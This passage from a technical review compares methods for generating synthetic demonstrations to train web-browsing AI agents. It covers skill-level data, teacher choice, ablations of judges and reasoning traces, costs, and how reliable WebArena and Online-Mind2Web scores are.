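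To address this, they generate practice for one skill at a time. The pipeline picks a control on a synthetic site, such as a price slider, and has a model write an instruction for using it. Another model carries out the instruction, and the software checks the result against the site's records. This produced 3,128 trajectories at about four cents each. For comparison, they used InSTA's method to collect the same amount of whole-task data on the same sites.

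They trained Qwen3.5-4B on each set. A copy of the model without this training acted as a planner, dividing each task into single interactions for the trained model to carry out.

| Training data | New synthetic sites (%) | WebArena-Lite (%) | WebVoyager (%) | Online-Mind2Web (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 30.7 | 59.9 | 21.8 |
| Whole tasks | 47.8 | 34.2 | 62.1 | 23.2 |
| Single skills | 58.1 | 36.4 | 65.5 | 33.9 |

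Agents trained on the single-skill data did better on all four tests, although only the gap on Online-Mind2Web is clearly too large to be due to chance. What agents practice can therefore matter even when the websites and the amount of data stay the same.

But the single-skill data contained hardly any long tasks. Without the planner, training lowered the model's score on Online-Mind2Web from 17.9% to 8.6%, because the model had learned to stop after one interaction.

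### Errors, dead ends and missing information

A pipeline that keeps only successful attempts has few examples of an agent recovering when something goes wrong. This may be one reason BrowserForge's student so often got stuck repeating useless actions. Tang and colleagues conclude that it fails to detect when an action has no effect. In nine of the 100 attempts they examined, the site blocked the agent instead, for example with a CAPTCHA. The agent recognised the block but couldn't get past it.

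Simply keeping the failed attempts doesn't seem to help. *TimeWarp* (2026) compares three student models trained with and without the teacher's failures. Including the failures changed each model's score by less than one point, and not always in the same direction. The failures did no harm there, whereas BrowserForge's raw data gave no benefit until the researchers cleaned them. The two datasets may contain very different proportions of failures.

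A more direct approach is to create the missing situations. Pham-Dinh and colleagues added 629 trajectories, about 14% of their training set, in which the agent makes a mistake and then corrects it. Their main results don't show how much these trajectories contributed. *WebGym* (2026), which trains agents by reinforcement learning, removes any step that leaves the screen unchanged, even when the attempt succeeds. Removing these steps made training considerably more efficient. It discourages useless clicks but doesn't show the agent what to do instead.

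Sometimes the agent should stop and ask the user a question. If someone wants to register for a workshop but hasn't given a name, the agent can't finish the form without inventing one. The pipeline in *Fara-1.5* includes a simulated user who can supply missing details. It distinguishes situations by whether the user has given permission for the final step, specified the task fully and provided the necessary personal information. These conditions give eight combinations, and the right behaviour depends on the combination. If the user has given permission and all the details, for example, the agent should submit the form without asking.

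The data probably also contain few impossible tasks. Most pipelines discard a task if no agent completes it, so the student model is rarely trained to report that a site doesn't offer what the user wants.

### Measuring the variety of tasks

A large dataset can still consist mostly of searches, so a count of demonstrations says little about variety. Murty and colleagues measured variety with perplexity. They had GPT-4o read the instructions for each site, name the common intents, such as finding a recipe or booking a flight, and assign each instruction to one of them. With pᵢ for the share of instructions that have intent i,

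perplexity = exp(− Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The result is the number of equally common intents that would be just as varied. Suppose a shop has 100 instructions, 25 each for searching, comparing products, filling the cart and checking an order. The perplexity is 4. If 70 of the instructions are searches and the other intents have 10 each, it falls to

exp(−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1)) = exp(0.94) = 2.56

There are still four intents, but the data are only about as varied as if there were two or three.

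NNetNav's data have an average of 21 intents on self-hosted sites and 25 on live ones, with average perplexities of 13.5 and 16.2. Perplexity would equal the number of intents if every intent were equally common, so both perplexities are about 65% of their maximum. The live sites had more kinds of task, but the instructions were spread about as evenly in both groups.

The measure depends on how finely GPT-4o divides the intents. It also leaves out anything the explorer never found. For example, if the shop above accepts returns but no instruction mentions them, the perplexity is still 4.

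*AutoSurfer* measures how varied tasks are without sorting them into categories. It converts task titles into vectors, calculates the average similarity between pairs, and subtracts the result from 1. AutoSurfer's tasks scored 0.777, compared with 0.746 for both OS-Genesis and SynthAgent. It is hard to know what this 0.03 difference means in practice, and impossible tasks can raise the score as easily as useful ones.

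### Does practice on some sites help on others?

Murty and colleagues tested how the choice of training websites affects performance by training three copies of Llama-3.1-8B on NNetNav demonstrations. The first copy used only demonstrations from WebArena's self-hosted sites, the second used only those from live sites, and the third used both. A different copy scored best on each of the two benchmarks.

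| Training data | WebArena (%) | WebVoyager (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Self-hosted sites | 16.3 | 28.1 |
| Live sites | 9.5 | 35.2 |
| Both | 14.9 | 34.1 |

Training on self-hosted sites raised the WebVoyager score 23.7 points above the untrained model's, about three quarters of the 30.8 points gained by training on the live sites themselves. The researchers nonetheless describe the transfer from self-hosted to live sites as poor. Training on live-site data produced just over half of the possible gain on WebArena. Some of this shared benefit probably comes from practice with the command format, which is the same everywhere.

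Although combining the data nearly doubled the number of demonstrations, it didn't produce the best student on either benchmark. The losses are small, about 11 tasks on WebArena and six on WebVoyager, but there is no sign that adding a different group of sites helped overall.

Data from the tested group of sites helped on most individual sites. The researchers count 13 of 18, but their table shows 14, because four of the five WebArena sites improved, not three. The exception was WebArena's map, where the student trained only on live sites scored 14.8% and adding the self-hosted data lowered this to 10.9%. The student trained only on self-hosted data scored 15.6%. The researchers suspect that Google Maps is the cause, since it handles loosely worded searches and WebArena's map doesn't. A habit that works on one site can therefore cause failures on another. Each live site has only about 43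 tasks, so many of the differences there amount to one or two tasks.

### Many sites or a few in depth?

Researchers disagree about whether to collect a few trajectories from each of many sites or many trajectories from a few sites. Tang and colleagues argue that earlier pipelines added trajectories but kept drawing them from the same narrow set of sites. *AutoSurfer* argues that Explorer's average of fewer than two trajectories per site is too low for an agent to learn how any of the sites works.

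Part of the disagreement arises because studies test different things. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) defines "task scaling" as adding goals, constraints and starting conditions while the environment's rules stay fixed. Task scaling helps an agent generalise within that environment. A company that wants an agent for its own shop needs this, but a general assistant must also handle shops it has never visited.

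The best evidence for training in depth on one site comes from tests on sites the models had seen in training. AutoSurfer trained a separate model for each of the four WebArena sites, and these did almost as well overall as its single model trained on all four, so data from the other three sites added almost nothing. A newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, completed one of the 26 forum tasks before training on that forum alone and eight afterward.

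More data from the same sites eventually bring smaller gains. Lù and Reddy trained Qwen3.5-9B on increasingly large parts of their dataset, whose trajectories come from six sites. On 381 WebArena tasks, the success rate was 32.0% with 285 trajectories, barely above the untrained model's 31.0%. The next 430 trajectories added 5.0 percentage points, the next 715 added 3.2, and the last 892 added 1.3.

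Several studies report that agents improve as the number of training sites grows. BrowserForge's smaller student gained 1.7 points on Online-Mind2Web from 100,000 training steps and 7.7 points from 200,000. But every trajectory comes from a different site, so the number of sites and the amount of data rose together. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) also reports that scores on WebArena and Online-Mind2Web generally rose as agents trained on more recreated sites. However, it compared checkpoints from different stages of training, so the agents with more sites may also have trained for longer.

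*Agent-World* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that use software tools. Their average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments grew from zero to 1,978, with smaller gains after the first 500. Websites may differ, but the result suggests that adding more of them would also bring diminishing returns.

*Fara-1.5* states that the diversity of environments matters more than the volume of data. It also warns that shallow environments add little however many trajectories they yield, and its six replicas are deliberately detailed. On this view, an agent needs many environments, each deep enough to require some understanding of how the application works.

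A fair test would compare, say, 10,000 trajectories from ten sites with 10,000 from 10,000 sites, using the same teacher and filters, and test both students on familiar and unfamiliar sites. None of these experiments does this. BrowserForge compared its trajectories with equal amounts of other public data, but the datasets differed in cleaning as well as in sites. Ou and colleagues compared 9,000 human-recorded steps from Mind2Web with 9,000 of Synatra's. The human data raised CodeLlama's MiniWoB++ score by 4.0 points and left its WebArena score at zero, while Synatra's data raised the two scores by 17.8 and 4.6 points. Ou and colleagues suspect that the variety of tasks explains part of the difference. Mind2Web's recordings also lack written answers and a clear stopping point, but adding examples of these from Synatra didn't close the gap.

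*WEASEL* (2026) fixes the number of training steps and varies which ones the student trains on. It scores each step for its relevance to the goal, and pairs of steps for how much their pages, websites and interactions differ. It then builds the training set one step at a time, balancing relevance against variety. With AgentTrek's data, this improved Qwen3-8B's score on WebArena-Lite by 4.8 points. Variety can therefore help without any extra data, but the method also selects for relevance, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the number of websites.

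## What decides how much the student learns?

Two tests have compared synthetic demonstrations with the human recordings in Mind2Web, with opposite results. On WebArena, Ou and colleagues found Synatra's steps more useful than the same number of human ones. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on AgentTrek's trajectories, on Mind2Web's, or on both, and found that the human recordings worked better than the synthetic ones on a version of Mind2Web's own test.

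The design of each test favours the student that scored higher on it. WebArena tasks end with a stop command and often a written answer. Mind2Web's recordings contain neither, though this doesn't fully explain Synatra's lead. Mind2Web's test doesn't cover stopping, and it counts an action as correct only if it matches the recorded one. This helps a student trained on the same kind of recordings, because it has practised the workers' habits, such as which of two equivalent links they prefer.

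The table gives the share of steps that Xu and colleagues' students got right. "Familiar" means the site or domain appears in Mind2Web's training set.

| Training data | New tasks on familiar sites (%) | New sites in familiar domains (%) | New domains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrek | 40.9 | 35.1 | 42.1 |
| Mind2Web | 50.9 | 44.9 | 47.7 |
| Both | 55.7 | 51.4 | 52.6 |

The human data's lead shrinks from about ten points to 5.6 in new domains, where the test least resembles the recordings. In a second run, AgentTrek's synthetic data reached 45.0% in new domains, compared with 47.7% for the human data, but trailed by 8.3 and 7.4 points in the other two comparisons. Xu and colleagues conclude from the new-domain result, the most favourable of the three, that synthetic data are approaching the level of human data. The synthetic set was also much larger, at roughly 120,000 steps compared with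 7,000.

Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test in *MolmoWeb*. They gave the same tasks to crowdworkers and to an agent built on Gemini 3 Flash, collected 2,700 trajectories from each, and trained the same model separately on each set. Training on the synthetic set produced higher scores on all three benchmarks: 53.0% against 35.4% on WebVoyager, 16.8% against 9.0% on Online-Mind2Web, and 24.4% against 19.8% on DeepShop, a set of shopping tasks.

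They suggest that people are harder to imitate because they explore unfamiliar sites and take detours. In the full dataset, human trajectories average 20.8 steps, compared with 11.4 for the agent's. People also scroll by varying amounts, while the agent always scrolls by one screen. The agent reads the accessibility tree, which may help it take a more direct route. The WebVoyager result may overstate the advantage of synthetic data, since the pipeline selects trajectories with the same judge that scores the benchmark. But synthetic data also led to better results on Online-Mind2Web, which uses a different judge.

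Combining human and synthetic trajectories helped on Mind2Web's test but made little difference on the live sites. When Gupta and colleagues added 28,000 human trajectories to 106,000 synthetic ones, the WebVoyager score rose by 0.7 points and the Online-Mind2Web score fell by 0.6. They suspect that the two sets reflect different ways of working that the model can't easily combine. After training on both, it almost always scrolled the whole page, as the synthetic agent does, whereas a model trained only on human data also scrolled individual elements.

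### What a step costs

In Ou and colleagues' data, a synthetic step cost $0.031, about a third as much as a human step, at about $0.089. They report that a synthetic demonstration costs about 3% as much as a human one, but that figure compares a single synthetic step with a whole human trajectory, which cost $0.80 and yielded about nine steps. The table gives the cost per step for other pipelines, using Gupta and colleagues' figure for the length of FaraGen's trajectories.

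| Source | Cost per trajectory | Average steps | Cents per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaraGen | About $1.00 | 6.9 | 14.5 |
| Mind2Web's workers | $0.80 | 9 | 8.9 |
| AgentTrek | $0.55 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Explorer | $0.28 | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| Synatra | None, single steps only | 1 | 3.1 |
| Go-Browse | $0.10 | About 4 | 2.6 |

Most synthetic steps cost between 30% and 50% as much as a human step, and FaraGen's cost more. The figures are only roughly comparable, because they leave out different costs.

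A low price per step also doesn't guarantee good value. On Mind2Web's test, training on about $800 worth of human recordings worked better than training on about $5,500 worth of AgentTrek's replays. The same human recordings didn't improve CodeLlama's results on WebArena.

### An annotation team made of models

Lù and Reddy studied what makes synthetic data useful by building a pipeline and then removing or changing its parts. They call it Agent-as-Annotators because models take over the jobs of a human annotation team. It works as follows:

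1. A model writes 250 personas. One is Liam O'Connor, a senior graphic designer who takes photographs on film.
2. An agent explores each of WebArena's six sites as each persona, for up to 20 steps at a time.
3. A model writes two tasks from each of the 1,500 explorations, each with a hint for the judge. One of Liam's tasks is to find a forum post about urban exploration and reply with a comment on the value of texture and grit. The hint explains that the comment must appear on the post's page.
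4. An agent attempts the task on a freshly reset site. It receives the instruction but not the persona, the hint or the record of the exploration.
5. A judge receives the actions, the final page and the hint. It checks for loops and side effects before it decides whether the attempt succeeded.

Gemini 3 Pro explores the sites, writes the tasks, attempts them and judges the attempts. It accepted 2,322 of the 3,000 attempts. As in NNetNav, the tasks come from exploration, so they can refer to real users and products. But the demonstrations are new attempts at those tasks, without the detours made during exploration.

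Lù and Reddy trained Qwen3.5-9B on the accepted trajectories. The last column gives the share of the original gap between student and teacher that the training closed.

| Benchmark | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Teacher (%) | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 31.0 | 41.5 | 51.2 | 52 |
| MiniWoB++ | 63.2 | 69.0 | 74.7 | 50 |
| WorkArena L1 | 33.3 | 51.5 | 79.7 | 39 |
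| VisualWebArena | 28.5 | 33.9 | 49.0 | 26 |
| WorkArena++ L2 | 2.2 | 9.7 | 41.6 | 19 |

On WebArena, the trained student matched the untrained Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size. The training data came from the same sites but covered different tasks.

The WorkArena gain is more surprising because the training data contains no ServiceNow pages. After training, the student completed 60 more of the 330 L1 tasks. Of those, 35 were catalogue orders, where its success rate rose from 57.8% to 96.7%. In one of these tasks, the untrained model cycled through a laptop's options for 15 actions without placing the order, while the trained model placed it in five. The skill of filling in and submitting a form transfers easily between sites. The success rate on list filtering stayed at 1.7%. Of the 26 L2 tasks that can't be completed, the student recognised one as impossible before training and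 none afterwards, as one might expect from training only on successes.

### Judges, hints and reasoning traces

Lù and Reddy then changed one part of the pipeline at a time and retrained the student. All scores are for the same 381 WebArena tasks.

| Training data | Trajectories | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.0 |
| Full pipeline | 2,322 | 41.5 |
| No judge, failures included | 2,999 | 37.0 |
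| No reasoning traces | 2,322 | 33.6 |
| Each block of reasoning cut to 500 characters | 2,322 | 31.0 |
| Each block of reasoning cut to 250 characters | 2,322 | 26.8 |
| Smaller set, judged with hints | 600 | 37.8 |
| Smaller set, judged without hints | 600 | 35.4 |

Without the judge, the student scored 4.5 points lower even though it had more data. It still got most of the benefit, presumably because more than three quarters of the unfiltered attempts were good. Hints made a difference of 2.4 points, or nine tasks, which could be chance.

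When the judge evaluated 2,968 trajectories again without the hints, 632 of its verdicts changed. Lù and Reddy write that 144 of these 632 trajectories passed with the hints and failed without them. But they also call these 144 "false positives that hints helped catch", which would mean that the trajectories failed with the hints and passed without them. It is therefore unclear whether the hints mainly made the judge stricter or more lenient.

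Reasoning traces mattered most. Removing them from the training data erased 7.9 of the 10.5 points the student had gained. An action such as `click('52')` doesn't show why it was chosen, and training on bare actions may also discourage a model from reasoning before it acts. Cutting the traces short was even worse than removing them, and Lù and Reddy suggest this is because the student learned to break off its reasoning mid-thought.

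Reasoning traces don't always help this much. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on another model's successful trajectories, with and without that model's reasoning. On τ-Bench retail, a simulated customer service job, the student scored 16.5% with the reasoning and 12.8% without it. On Travel Planner, a test of planning with tools, it scored 26.0% with the reasoning and 29.8% without it. Neither benchmark involves a browser, and reasoning may help more on web tasks.

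Lù and Reddy acknowledge that they haven't measured the judge's errors against human labels, that all their teachers belong to the Gemini family, and that they didn't test the pipeline without personas. They also list only one random seed for training, so a repeat could give somewhat different scores.

### More data from the same pipeline

Lù and Reddy's gains shrank as they added trajectories. They describe the growth as log-linear, meaning each doubling of the data adds about the same number of points. Starting from their smallest set of 285 trajectories, the gains were 3.8, 3.2 and 1.9 points per doubling, so growth may be slowing even on a log scale. But the last gain was only five tasks, and the student trained on the 600 trajectories judged with hints scored slightly higher than the one trained on 715 here (37.8% against 37.0%).

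Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern with a much larger dataset. Their model scored 44.5% on WebVoyager when trained with 1% of the data, 63.2% with 10%, and 68.5% with all of it. On Online-Mind2Web, it scored 11.7%, 20.4% and 21.9%. The last 90% of the data added only 5.3 points on WebVoyager and 1.5 on Online-Mind2Web. Xu and colleagues' student also stopped improving on new sites in familiar domains, scoring 38.0% with 80% of AgentTrek's data and 37.5% with all of it.

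A team with a working pipeline may therefore gain more from better demonstrations than from a larger number of them.

### Which model should be the teacher?

The choice of teacher affected the student's score more than any increase in data beyond the first few hundred trajectories. Lù and Reddy had three Gemini models attempt the same 3,000 tasks and trained Qwen3-VL-8B on each model's accepted attempts. The student scored 36.2% on WebArena with Gemini 3 Pro as the teacher, 27.0% with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and 24.9% with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

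Gemini 3 Pro was the best teacher, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest WebArena score, completing 53.8% of the benchmark's tasks compared with 51.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro did better on the tasks that the teachers had to demonstrate. Depending on the site, 69% to 85% of its attempts were accepted, compared with 45% to 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16% to 46% for Flash.

The judge's errors could explain part of this. If it accepts 85% of successes and 15% of failures, Gemini 3 Pro's overall acceptance rate of 77% implies that about 2% of the kept trajectories were wrong. At Flash's rate of 35%, about 31% would be wrong. A weak teacher also leaves out the harder tasks, because it rarely completes them.

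Letting the teacher think longer made the data worse. Qwen3.5-9B scored 31.0% without training. Training on data from Gemini 3 Pro with a reduced thinking budget raised its score to 41.5%, but training on data the same teacher produced with a high budget lowered it to 24.4%. The teacher also succeeded less often with the high budget, but still produced nearly as many training examples.

Lù and Reddy suggest that a teacher with a high budget does more of its thinking in hidden text, leaving the student only a summary to learn from. This fits the results with shortened traces, where partial reasoning was worse than none. The explanation is still a hypothesis, but the drop is large enough to justify checking a teacher's visible reasoning before paying for thousands of trajectories.

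*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested four teachers on command-line tasks. It used only tasks that all four had solved, with 8,100 successful trajectories from each, so differences in the teachers' success rates couldn't affect the results. The scores are for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score (%) | Average turns | Qwen3-8B student (%) | Qwen3-32B student (%) |
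|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

The teacher that was best at solving problems produced the worst students, while the weakest solver produced the best. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how often a teacher inspects its environment. DeepSeek typically listed a folder before creating a file in it, or read a script before running it. A relevant check preceded 13.4% of its actions, compared with 2.5% of Claude's. When the researchers excluded these checks from the loss, the larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 17.2%. Excluding the same number of random turns lowered it only to 19.1%.

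DeepSeek's trajectories also contain nearly twice as many turns as Claude's, so its students had more steps to learn from. The finding may apply less to browsers, where the agent automatically receives the new page after every action. But a web teacher can still skip useful checks, such as opening the cart before reporting that the fax machine is in it.

### Learning from the student's own mistakes

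Even a good teacher's demonstrations cover only the pages the teacher visits. A student that makes a mistake may reach a page its training didn't cover and then make more mistakes. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps. In an older method, DAgger, an expert supplies the right action in the situations the student reaches, which reduces the growth to proportional to the number of steps. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes a similar shift in research on language-model agents, from collecting more teacher trajectories to getting the teacher's advice on what the student has done.

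*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) applies this idea to web agents. The student first imitates a teacher's successful demonstrations and then attempts the training tasks itself. The teacher reads each failed attempt, finds the first mistake, and rewrites the student's reasoning, notes and actions from that point on.

In one example, the agent has to order several products and report their confirmation codes. It has just bought juice, but its note for later mentions only that it is clicking the search box for the next product. The corrected version fixes the note as well as the click, so the agent writes down the juice's code and returns to the shop's page.

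The teacher's wording causes a second problem. Ishmam and Marino measure how unfamiliar a correction is to the student with

Π = average of −log p(teacher's tokens) − average of −log p(student's tokens)

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token. If the student typically gives its own tokens a probability of 0.8 and the teacher's 0.3, the averages are 0.22 and 1.20, and Π is 0.98. Most of this unfamiliarity lies in the reasoning, not the action. Suppose a correction has 100 reasoning tokens with an average loss of 1.20 and five action tokens with an average of 0.69. The action then accounts for less than 3% of the total loss, so training mostly teaches the student to write like the teacher.

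Ishmam and Marino therefore have the teacher imitate the student's style, using the student's successful attempts as examples. They also give more weight to the parts of the reasoning that make the corrected action more probable. In the juice example, the sentence about returning to the shop has a weight of 0.90 and the sentence about the code 0.10. A penalty keeps the reasoning close to what the student would have written but leaves the action free to change.

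This method scored 5.5 to 10.7 points higher than imitation, reinforcement learning and other ways of editing failures on TimeWarp, a benchmark that tests agents on old and new designs of the same websites. Familiar wording alone is not enough, though. Lù and Reddy's students had a lower training loss on Flash's data than on Gemini 3 Pro's, but those trained on Flash's data did much worse on WebArena.

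### Help that only the teacher receives

Tutorials let AgentTrek's teacher demonstrate tasks it couldn't complete alone. But a student that has to act without the tutorial may learn to make choices it has no evidence for.

The difference between the two policies is measurable. With u for the extra information and the other symbols as before, it is

D = Σ π(a | g, u, h, o) log [ π(a | g, u, h, o) / π(a | g, h, o) ]

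where the sum runs over the possible actions. Suppose a tutorial tells the teacher that a setting is under "Account", so it clicks there with probability 0.9 and on "Settings" with probability 0.1. If the student's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, D is only 0.04, because it would probably have made the same choice. If they are 0.3 and 0.7, D is 0.79, and the demonstration requires a guess that the student has no good reason to make.

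Penaloza and colleagues studied this by using one model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher received information taken from a stronger model's successful trajectories. They tried three kinds of information: a full list of actions, the names of the actions without their details, and a hint that the weaker model had written after reading the trajectory.

Students usually ended up with lower scores when D started high. On τ-Bench, training only the student role worked best when the help was just a list of action names, because this changed the teacher's behaviour least. On Travel Planner, some of the help initially made Qwen3-8B worse at the tasks, and training only the student role then did not improve it. Training both roles together was the most reliable, because the teacher also learned to use the help in ways the student could follow.

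This method uses reinforcement learning, so the results don't carry over directly to fine-tuning on AgentTrek's replays. But they suggest that a tutorial is most useful when it reminds the teacher of a route that the student could work out from the page. Penaloza and colleagues also penalised words such as "hint" in the teacher's reasoning. This made little difference to the final scores, so the references to tutorials in AgentTrek's reasoning may do less harm than one would expect.

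### Can a student surpass its teacher?

Students usually perform worse than their teachers. Lù and Reddy's student scored lower than its teacher on all five benchmarks. Gupta and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 78.2% on WebVoyager, while the Gemini agent that generated most of its synthetic data scored 85.6%. The student's task was also harder, because it worked from screenshots and had to find the right point to click.

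Filtering out failures can reverse the order, as it did for InSTA's small student, and it helped NNetNav's Llama improve through self-training. Filtering can't supply demonstrations of tasks that the teacher never completes, but tutorials and other help sometimes can. With such help, Penaloza and colleagues' Qwen3-8B reached 44.1% on Travel Planner, close to the 45.0% scored by the far larger DeepSeek model that supplied the trajectories. On τ-Bench retail, it reached 31.1%, well short of DeepSeek's 51.3%.

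AgentTrek's larger student scored 22.4% on WebArena. That appears to beat its teacher, GPT-4o, but it is well below the 31.5% that Lù and Reddy list for GPT-4o, using different agent software and about half of the benchmark's tasks.

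## How good are the resulting agents, and can the scores be trusted?

In 2024, Synatra's student went from completing 0% of WebArena's tasks to 6.3% after training on synthetic demonstrations. In 2026, Lù and Reddy's student went from 30.2% to 42.1%. Most of the difference between their final scores existed before this training. Both students scored well below the 78% that people managed on a sample of the tasks.

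### WebArena scores from 2024 to 2026

The table lists students trained only on synthetic demonstrations. The fifth column shows whether the demonstrations came from the same self-hosted sites as the test.

| Year | Pipeline | Student | Teacher | WebArena's own sites? | Tasks in test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Synatra | CodeLlama-7B | A model that invented the pages | No | 812 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
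| 2024 | NNetNav | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | 812 | 1.0 | 16.3 |
| 2024 | NNetNav, live sites only | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | No | 812 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| 2024 | OS-Genesis | Qwen2-VL-7B | GPT-4o | Yes | 241 | 7.5 | 10.8 |
| 2025 | AgentTrek | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | No | 812 | 3.8 | 10.5 |
| 2025 | AgentTrek | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4o | No | 812 | Not reported | 22.4 |
| 2025 | Learn-by-interact | Codestral-22B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 812 | 4.7 | 24.2 |
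| 2025 | Go-Browse | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two smaller models | Yes | 812 | 8.3 | 21.7 |
| 2025 | WebSynthesis | Qwen2.5-7B | An agent in a simulator | Through the simulator | 134 | 2.2 | 14.9 |
| 2025 | SynthAgent | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4.1 | Yes | 226 | 8.8 | 20.8 |
| 2026 | WebWorld | Qwen3-8B | An agent in a simulator | No | 812 | 9.8 | 20.7 |
| 2026 | AutoSurfer | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4.1 | Yes | 194 | 9.4 | 24.2 |
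| 2026 | Agent-as-Annotators | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 812 | 30.2 | 42.1 |

The agents' scores have risen since 2024, but training hasn't added more points. NNetNav added 15.3 points in 2024, Go-Browse 13.4 in 2025 and Agent-as-Annotators 11.9 in 2026. However, a point is probably harder to gain from a starting score of 30% than from 1%.

Later results aren't always higher. In August 2026, *SynWeaver* reported that training on 822 demonstrations raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 11.95% to 19.91%. Lù and Reddy's student model had scored more than twice as high in April.

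### One model, four scores

Papers report at least four different WebArena scores for GPT-4o: 13.1% (Xu and colleagues, in the AgentTrek paper), 13.2% (Feng, Bo and colleagues, 2026, in *From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks*), 26.6% (Xiao and colleagues) and 31.5% (Lù and Reddy). This 18-point spread is larger than almost every gain in the table.

Much of the variation in scores probably comes from the agent software, which connects the model to the browser. This software determines which commands the model can use, how it receives the page, how much history it keeps and how many steps it may take. Feng and colleagues' agents read HTML on WebArena, Gao and colleagues' read accessibility trees, and Lù and Reddy's receive a tree and a screenshot. The scores of untrained models vary too, with Qwen2.5-7B starting at 2.2%, 3.8% or 8.3% in the table, depending on who tested it.

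Lù and Reddy took their GPT-4o score from published runs of the same agent software they used, which makes that comparison unusually fair, but those runs were six to twelve months older and used an earlier version of the software. Lù and Reddy acknowledge that their lead over Go-Browse is partly due to differences in software and page format.

Papers also test their agents on different sets of tasks. Many papers on reinforcement learning use WebArena-Lite, a subset of 165 tasks. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) explains that the full benchmark is large and contains many similar tasks, while the subset is more balanced. Lù and Reddy left two papers out of their comparison because they used WebArena-Lite. Their own student scored about the same on a different subset of 381 tasks (41.5%) as on all 812 (42.1%).

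Scores can also change between versions of a paper. Murty and colleagues list AgentTrek's 32-billion-parameter student at 16.3%, but the later version of the AgentTrek paper gives 22.4%, a difference of about 50 tasks. Both papers give 10.5% for the smaller student, and that score has some independent support. When Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a sample of AgentTrek's data, the model completed 13 of 134 tasks (9.70%) in one comparison and 16 (11.94%) in another.

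Tables copied from other papers need checking too. Lù and Reddy list NNetNav's 8-billion-parameter model at 18.8%, but Murty and colleagues' best score was 16.3%. The higher figure presumably comes from Go-Browse, where a different model was trained on NNetNav's data.

### How much of a difference is luck?

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that people might set, so an agent's score depends partly on which tasks are in it. For a success rate p on n tasks, the standard error is

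√(p(1 − p) / n)

*Adapting Web Agents with Synthetic Supervision* describes a test of 226 tasks, one for each single-site WebArena template. SynthAgent's student completed 47 tasks, or 20.8%, so the standard error of its score is √(0.208 × 0.792 / 226) = 0.027, or 2.7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 15.5% to 26.1% and includes six other scores in the table above.

The full benchmark is more precise, but by less than its size suggests. For a score of 20% on 812 independent tasks, the formula gives an error of 1.4 points. However, WebArena's tasks come from only 241 templates, and an agent that can find one customer's last order can probably find another's. If agents always passed or failed all the tasks from a template together, the error would be 2.6 points, so the true error is somewhere between 1.4 and 2.6 points.

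Comparisons between pipelines are weaker still. With the same base model, training on *SynWeaver*'s data led to 45 completed tasks out of 226, and training on SynthAgent's led to 38. Testing both models on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because only tasks that one completed and the other didn't affect the difference. Suppose there were 20 tasks that only the *SynWeaver* model completed and 13 that only the SynthAgent model completed. The standard error of the difference would then be about √(20 + 13), or 5.7 tasks, and the lead of seven is not much larger than that.

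Gains over untrained models are usually safer. SynthAgent's 12-point gain is about four times its standard error, but its baseline needs checking. The untrained model's percentages for individual sites fit 66 successes out of 750 tasks, not a test of 226. Xiao and colleagues' baseline has a similar discrepancy. Their published standard error of 1.4 points for the trained Qwen3-8B fits the full benchmark, but the 1.8 points for the untrained model fits only about 270 tasks. In both cases, the researchers may have compared a trained model with a baseline measured on a different set of tasks.

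None of these errors includes the variation from training the student again, which can also change the score.

### Live sites and their judges

Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web because they suspected that published results on live sites were too optimistic. Browser Use, an open-source agent with a reported score of about 89% on WebVoyager, completed 30% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. OpenAI's Operator did best, at 61%, and most of the other recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. WebVoyager scores are higher partly because many of its tasks are easy. An agent that relied on Google searches completed 51% of the WebVoyager tasks.

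Online-Mind2Web is harder, but a model usually decides the score, and the choice of model matters a great deal. SynthAgent's researchers had three judges score their agents:

| Agent | GPT-4.1 as judge (%) | GPT-5.1 as judge (%) | WebJudge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 16.90 | 6.49 | 19.48 |
| With Self-Instruct's data | 17.67 | 13.00 | 19.67 |
| With OS-Genesis's data | 19.53 | 11.00 | 19.33 |
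| With SynthAgent's data | 31.67 | 15.67 | 23.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.00 | 18.67 | 27.00 |

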